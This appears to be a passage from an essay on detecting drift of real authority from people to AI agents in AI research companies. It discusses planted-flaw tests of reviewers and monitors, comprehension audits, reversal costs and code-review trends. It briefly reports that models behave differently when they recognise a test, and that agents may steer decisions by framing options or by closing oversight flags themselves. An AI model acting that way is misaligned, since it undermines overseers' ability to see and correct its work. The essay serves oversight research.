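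The wait would interrupt a self-reinforcing process, as the five-second halt did in the 2010 crash. Staff could test the new model before its code and judgments became part of its successor, while older models kept working. The wait would help only if the tests can reveal what is wrong with the model. That is uncertain because Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

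A company would also have good reason to avoid triggering the wait. If it introduced a much stronger model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up a third to a half of the time between models. It could instead introduce five models in a row, each 10 percent better than the last, and reach a 61 percent improvement without any single large step. To prevent this, the rule would have to compare each model with the last one that went through the wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

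A law would at least impose the delay on competitors as well. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that stopping alone would mainly change which company is in front. That is probably true, but the same reasoning leads every company to keep delegating to AI agents.

### Who controls the research

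AI companies have openly delegated most of the execution of their research and most of the routine safety review. The overall result so far, at least at Anthropic, is faster progress, which the companies wanted, so most of this is ordinary delegation. Drift towards strategic control that nobody granted is most likely in the choice of experiments, where people may keep approving research programmes after agents have determined which options they see. Nobody has published evidence that this has changed a company's direction.

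Kahn's test may give a different answer for the companies together than for each one alone. Each company chose to automate its research and would be unlikely to refuse the result. But Anthropic says that slowing AI development, if that were possible, would probably be good. Like the travellers in Ithaca, the companies may be making separate choices that add up to an outcome some of them would vote against. Governments and the public might refuse it too, but they have had little say and can see little of what is happening.

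Stopping a single agent is fairly easy, though not always quick. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Taking back all the work delegated to agents would be much harder. People would have to resume responsibility for a codebase that agents have mostly written, and some are out of practice. One Anthropic employee said in spring 2026 that they had not written any code for about five months. If only one company took the work back, it would also fall behind its rivals.

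So far the companies' leaders and senior researchers have gained the most influence, because each of them can now direct far more work. Agents have real authority over how the work gets done and over some of what people see of it. No public evidence shows that any agent has strategic control of a company's research, but, as with the assistant's bookings, an outsider might not be able to tell if one did.

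## How drift could be detected

An outsider can't see who really decides inside an AI company or most other organisations. The organisation itself can find out more if it keeps the right records. The easiest figure to collect is the approval rate, the share of a delegate's proposals that people accept, but it is very weak evidence of who decides.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose an AI agent sends a hospital's purchasing committee 1,000 proposals in a year. Thirty are flawed, for instance because they order a drug in the wrong strength. The committee rejects ten proposals, so its approval rate is 99 percent. Several very different committees would have similar rates:

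| What the committee does | Flawed proposals it rejects | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects every flawed proposal and nothing else | 30 | 97% |
| Rejects ten proposals, all flawed | 10 | 99% |
| Rejects ten proposals at random | Usually 0 or 1 | 99% |
| Rejects thirty proposals at random | Usually 0 to 2 | 97% |

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a committee is catching flawed proposals. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposals are flawed. A committee that rejects exactly those 30 has a 97 percent approval rate, and so does one that rejects 30 at random. If only 10 were flawed, a 99 percent approval rate could be a perfect result.

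The real committee doesn't know that thirty proposals are flawed. It can recheck its ten rejections to see how many were justified, but this won't reveal what it missed among the 990 approvals. Even if all ten rejections were correct, twenty flawed proposals got through. If the committee rechecked 50 random approvals, it would find one of those twenty on average, and would find none about 35 percent of the time.

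A change in the approval rate is more useful than the rate itself, because something must have caused it. If approvals rise from 90 to 99 percent in a year, either the agent has improved or the committee has started to approve its proposals with less scrutiny. The committee needs some other measure to tell which.

### Planting flaws on purpose

One solution is to plant flawed proposals, so that somebody knows how many there are to find. If the hospital plants 50 and the committee catches 20, the catch rate is 40 percent. With a sample of only 50, the 95 percent interval (the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well) is wide, from about 28 to 54 percent.

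The hospital can then estimate how many real flaws got through. If its ten real rejections were all correct, and those ten are 40 percent of the total, there were about 25 flawed proposals and the committee missed 15. Using the ends of the interval, the number missed ranges from 9 to 26, which includes the true figure of 20. This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the committee approves a planted proposal, somebody also has to withdraw it before a nurse gives anyone the wrong dose.

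Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to run two tests. In the first, testers would plant flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change containing a hidden way into the system, and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. In the second, they would plant flawed proposals for the largest decisions, such as whether to release a model, and count how many the people responsible override.

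Companies have started to test the automatic monitors. Apollo Research has planted failures in records of real agent work to see which ones the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. But Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

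Planted flaws also can't reveal every kind of drift, because a delegate can shape a decision without making any mistakes. The analysts in Anthropic's trial might have caught every planted coding error and still followed their agent on the four analytical choices.

### Airports and laboratories

American airports have tested their security staff with planted threats for years. In a 2016 report, GAO, the US government's audit office, describes a system that adds images of guns or explosives to X-ray pictures of real passengers' bags. Screeners who spot less than a target percentage of these images in a month have to take more training. The images also keep screeners alert and remind them what rare threats look like.

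The programme shows how easily such a measure can lapse. When airports introduced new X-ray machines, software problems forced them to switch the images off on some machines for long periods. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14 percent of airports reported no results. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the screening, had no procedure to check that every airport had sent its data.

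The TSA also sends testers through security disguised as passengers, with a forbidden object hidden on them or in their bags. In 2015 an outside contractor repeated tests that local TSA staff had been running, and the screeners did worse. A later report by GAO (2019) says the TSA put this down partly to local staff failing to keep their tests secret. The agency changed its methods:

- Airports can no longer recruit testers from among their own staff.
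- Local coordinators have to vary the time of day and the day of the month.
- Teams from headquarters repeat some of the local tests, and a large gap between the two detection rates suggests that the local results are unreliable.
- A separate inspection office tests several checkpoints at once and then leaves, because word spreads as soon as one checkpoint finds out.

These changes only partly worked. From late 2016 to early 2018, local and headquarters results agreed closely enough for checked baggage, but not for passenger checkpoints.

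Clinical laboratories face a similar requirement. Pistillo and colleagues note that US laboratories must process samples whose results are known to the regulator but not to them, alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions. Tests in laboratories and baggage screening are easy to score because a blood sample has a correct result and a bag either contains a gun or doesn't, but a choice between two research programmes is much harder to score.

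Reviewers at an AI company would probably also behave differently if they suspected a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how much people catch in ordinary work. The planted flaws could make reviewers more suspicious, because adding 50 flawed proposals to the hospital's 1,000 raises the flawed share from 3 to nearly 8 percent. Testers can reduce this problem by planting a few flaws at unpredictable times throughout the year. Reviewers may still be more alert than they would be without tests, which is a benefit as long as the tests continue.

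An organization can also find a weakness and not fix it. At a 2019 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, the chair quoted GAO's finding that the TSA's covert tests had identified nine vulnerabilities since 2015. The TSA had not formally resolved any of them by September 2018.

### Who wrote the list of options

To detect option framing, an organisation needs to know where its options came from. The closest existing proposal is one of fourteen metrics that Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, designed for AI companies. After each high-stakes decision, such as launching a training run or dividing computing power between teams, the people involved would answer a short survey. It would ask whether AI:

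- generated the options that people chose from
- supplied analysis that informed the decision
- drafted the documents
- made recommendations that people adopted without much change
- raised a risk that changed the decision.

They would also rate how crucial the AI's involvement was and describe any supervision it received. A company could add the survey to the form that managers already sign to approve a training run.

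Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the answers would be subjective and that researchers might play down the AI's role to protect their reputations. People may also not know the answer. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted it, but the estate agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, mostly denied it. In Anthropic's trial, too, few analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

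A record made at the time would be more reliable. It could list every option, who proposed it, who dropped it and why. The dropped options matter most, because the person making the final decision never sees them. At the research institute, the assistant turned down about 45 meeting requests a week, or more than 2,000 a year. A list of these requests sorted by department would have made the field station's missing meetings obvious to the director well before the money for a new building arrived.

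Such a record can't include options that nobody thought of. To find some of those, the principal needs a second list from someone who hasn't seen the delegate's. Suppose the hospital's agent lists eight ways to cut the cost of surgical gloves, a nurse lists ten, and four appear on both lists. The committee now has fourteen options instead of eight, and it can estimate how many are still missing. The agent found four of the nurse's ten, or 40 percent. If the agent's eight options are also about 40 percent of all the reasonable ones, there are about twenty in total, and about six are on neither list.

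The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. A second AI model would be quicker than a nurse, but models from different companies can have the same habits, as agents from Anthropic and OpenAI did in the coding tests. Lists from two such models would overlap heavily, and the committee would wrongly conclude that it had seen nearly everything.

### The cost of going back

To detect path dependence, an organization can track what it would cost to reverse course, including new contracts, moving data, retraining staff and the work lost in the meantime. Suppose the hospital would pay up to $200,000 to take purchasing back from its agent if it became unhappy with the results. Doing so would cost $100,000 at the start and 10 percent more each quarter as suppliers connect their systems to the agent. The cost reaches about $195,000 after seven quarters and $214,000 after eight. By then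 the hospital can no longer realistically go back, although the cost rose by only 10 percent between one quarterly review and the next.

The estimate should cover related decisions together, since fifty small losses can be worth reversing as a group but not one by one. It also shouldn't come only from the delegate, as it did for the Kaiser and the clinic's owner.

A rehearsal gives better evidence than an estimate. The hospital could switch the agent off in one department for a week and record how long orders take, how many contain mistakes and which tasks staff can no longer do. If staff needed two extra days to catch up this year and five the next, the hospital has become more dependent on the agent, whatever the contract says about cancelling it. Staff who know the date will prepare, as screeners do when they hear about a test. An unannounced rehearsal is therefore more informative, but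 more disruptive.

Chan and colleagues propose a related measure, a list of everything AI systems may do and how much human approval each action needs. They think it would be fairly easy to compile, because companies already have to set these permissions. They warn that the list may not match practice, since managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without much thought. But that mismatch can reveal drift, because the list records formal authority and the agents' activity logs are evidence of real authority. If the list stays the same for two years while the logs show agents launching more and more experiments unreviewed, real authority has moved to the agents.

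### Falling behind

Pace is the easiest of these problems to measure. If two reviewers have 80 hours a week between them and a proper review takes 20 minutes, they can handle 240 decisions a week. If 300 arrive, either the backlog grows by 60 a week or the average review shrinks to 16 minutes. If 960 arrive and no backlog forms, the reviewers are spending at most five minutes on each, which a manager who looks only at the backlog would miss.

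Chan and colleagues suggest using software to track how researchers spend their time, including how much they spend reviewing AI output. Staff may object to the surveillance, and the software can't measure how attentive they are. But dividing the review time by the number of decisions would show whether the time spent on each decision was falling.

Pistillo and colleagues would also track the time from an agent's action to its correction. They divide it into the time a monitor takes to flag the action, the time before a person looks at it, and the time it then takes someone to deal with it. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, nearly 90 percent of the time passed after a person had started reviewing the case, so a faster monitor would have saved little time.

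Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a sudden increase in this time as an alarm. People at Anthropic review about 50 flags a week. At that rate, they would need almost two years to clear 5,000 flags from a single incident. The company would surely review flags faster in an emergency, but nobody knows how much faster. It could also shorten the time by letting AI agents close the flags themselves, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report those cases separately.

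Slow correction matters less if there is little to correct. For the most demanding of Chan and colleagues' oversight metrics, the company would examine a random sample of the agents' finished work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. It would record what kind of human review each item had received, any defects, how serious they were and how long they took to find. If defects become more common while the amount of review stays the same, the work needs more oversight.

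A team that stops checking its work may appear to improve, because work that nobody examines has no recorded defects. Companies also tend to review risky work most closely, so review could appear to cause defects.

### Decisions reserved for people

A company can also decide in advance what it won't delegate. Pistillo and colleagues want each AI company to publish a list of such decisions, and suggest including large training runs, model releases and any weakening of agent oversight. The company would also describe every case where an agent made one of these decisions anyway. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions, but hasn't said which ones.

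Such a list would make Kahn's test much easier to apply, because the company would have said beforehand what it would refuse. But it protects only the decisions someone thought to include. It would cover a decision like the final recommendation in Anthropic's trial, but probably not the four analytical choices that strongly influenced that recommendation.

Pistillo and colleagues therefore add measures of what happens below the level of the list. These include how much computing power agents can use for experiments at their own discretion, and how far AI has taken over each kind of research task, with a warning for any line of research in which AI leads every task. Anthropic publishes only overall shares, so its figure of 26 percent could mean that AI leads about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or that it leads every task in a quarter of the projects, in which case those projects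 already run without a person leading any part of them.

### Asking people to explain the work

None of these measures shows whether people understand what they approve. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose to test this directly, with something like the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. Independent auditors who work inside the company choose a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They choose some at random and others because there are signs that nobody looked closely.
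2. They study the work in secret, then call in the people responsible at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
3. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what alternatives they weighed and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to produce answers.
4. At least one person must be able to answer on every important aspect, and must have understood it when the team approved the work. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since that is often beyond anyone in the field.
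5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company can't release or internally use any system that depends on the work until someone has put the problem right. Repeated failures can cost the whole unit its permission to release anything.

Individuals would not be punished for failing an audit, but Bodkin and colleagues still expect the prospect of one to change behaviour. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

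A small number of audits would reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, the chance that 17 randomly chosen ones all pass is 0.75 to the power of 17, or less than 1 percent.

| Share of projects that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

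However, one failure in 17 audits is too little to tell how common failures are, because it would fit a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 27 percent.

No company has tried these audits yet. They require expert auditors, and few are available. Auditors may also hesitate to fail a company that pays them or decides whether to let them in. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer a law that stops companies from choosing their own auditors.

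An audit could also miss drift caused by the agent's framing. The analysts in Anthropic's trial could explain their methods well, partly because they had adopted the agent's arguments, so most would probably have passed an audit. To detect this drift, an auditor would have to ask the analysts which alternatives they had considered before the agent gave its opinion, and compare their answers with the transcript.

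### Reviews that say less

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects, whose records are public. They studied pull requests, or proposed code changes, at 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written changes, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, at least 17 percent of the changes showed signs of AI use.

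People formally reviewed about 80 percent of ordinary contributors' changes that showed no sign of AI, the same share as before. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when every contributor was given equal weight. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code than they had on all changes in early 2024, with 36 percent as many on AI-assisted changes and 46 percent as many on the others.

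The formal review step therefore remained but had less substance, a change that an approval rate or a review rate would have missed. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, so if comments per line fell by a little over half, the total number of comments may have risen somewhat. Reviewers could have been working harder than before and still not have kept up with the added code.

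Fewer comments could also mean that the code is cleaner or that software now catches the small errors people used to point out. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only suggestive. The drop was sharper for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, usually with automation. Fewer than 30 percent of their changes received a human review in the latest figures, compared with about half in early 2024. Part of that drop came from a shift in which projects were active, since the rate was about 40 percent in projects active throughout.

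### What organisations have tried

| Measure | Experience so far |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws for human reviewers | Long used in airports and laboratories, but no published test at an AI company |
| Planted flaws for AI monitors | Apollo has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Time from action to correction | OpenAI has published it for an incident, and Anthropic says reviews almost always happen within a week |
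| How far AI leads research tasks | Anthropic publishes overall shares |
| Comments in code review | Measured in open-source projects |
| Survey on AI's part in large decisions, permission lists, defect samples | Proposed by Chan and colleagues |
| List of decisions reserved for people | Proposed by Pistillo and colleagues |
| Comprehension audits | Proposed, with no pilot yet |
| Records of dropped options, independent lists, reversal costs, rehearsals | No known results for AI agents |

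Chan and colleagues think the survey, the permission lists and the time tracking would be the easiest places for a company to start.

### Thresholds, targets and baselines

None of these figures has an agreed threshold for action. Bodkin and colleagues criticize Chan and colleagues' metrics for this and offer their own audits as a clear threshold. But the auditors would still have to judge what counts as adequate understanding, and the grading rules are untested.

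For ordinary mistakes, the cost of errors can set a limit on spending for extra review. If the hospital's committee catches 40 percent of 30 flawed proposals a year and each one it misses costs $10,000, raising the catch rate to 70 percent would save $90,000 a year, so the extra review is worth up to that amount. This calculation helps much less with decisions that nobody can undo or whose cost nobody can estimate.

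When a figure affects people's careers, they have a reason to improve the figure instead of the work. A committee under pressure to reject more can reject harmless proposals, and a review team can close flags without reading them. An agent trained to offer more alternatives can pad its list with near-duplicates, such as imaging on Wednesday and imaging on Friday. The TSA partly addressed this problem in 2018, when it began to judge airport security directors in part on how closely their local test results matched those of the headquarters teams, a standard they can't meet just by reporting higher scores.

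The most awkward gap is the missing baseline, since few organisations measured how carefully people reviewed proposals before AI agents began writing them. Bodkin and colleagues could go back to early 2024 because open-source projects keep public records. An organisation without a baseline can still create one by choosing a few percent of decisions at random and having people make them without the agent. Comparisons like this can reveal effects that an overall score would hide. The Transmitter mentions a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance, and the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it.

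A baseline is most valuable when change is slow. Suppose reviewers' true catch rate falls from 60 to 40 percent over ten quarters, two points a quarter, and the company plants 50 flaws each quarter. Chance alone can move each result by more than ten points, so a manager who compares each quarter with the previous one will see only noise. Comparing all of the first year's results with all of the last year's would usually reveal the decline, if the company still has the first year's results and still plants flaws of the same difficulty. Without the first year's results, the company has the same blind spot as police-patrol oversight of government agencies.
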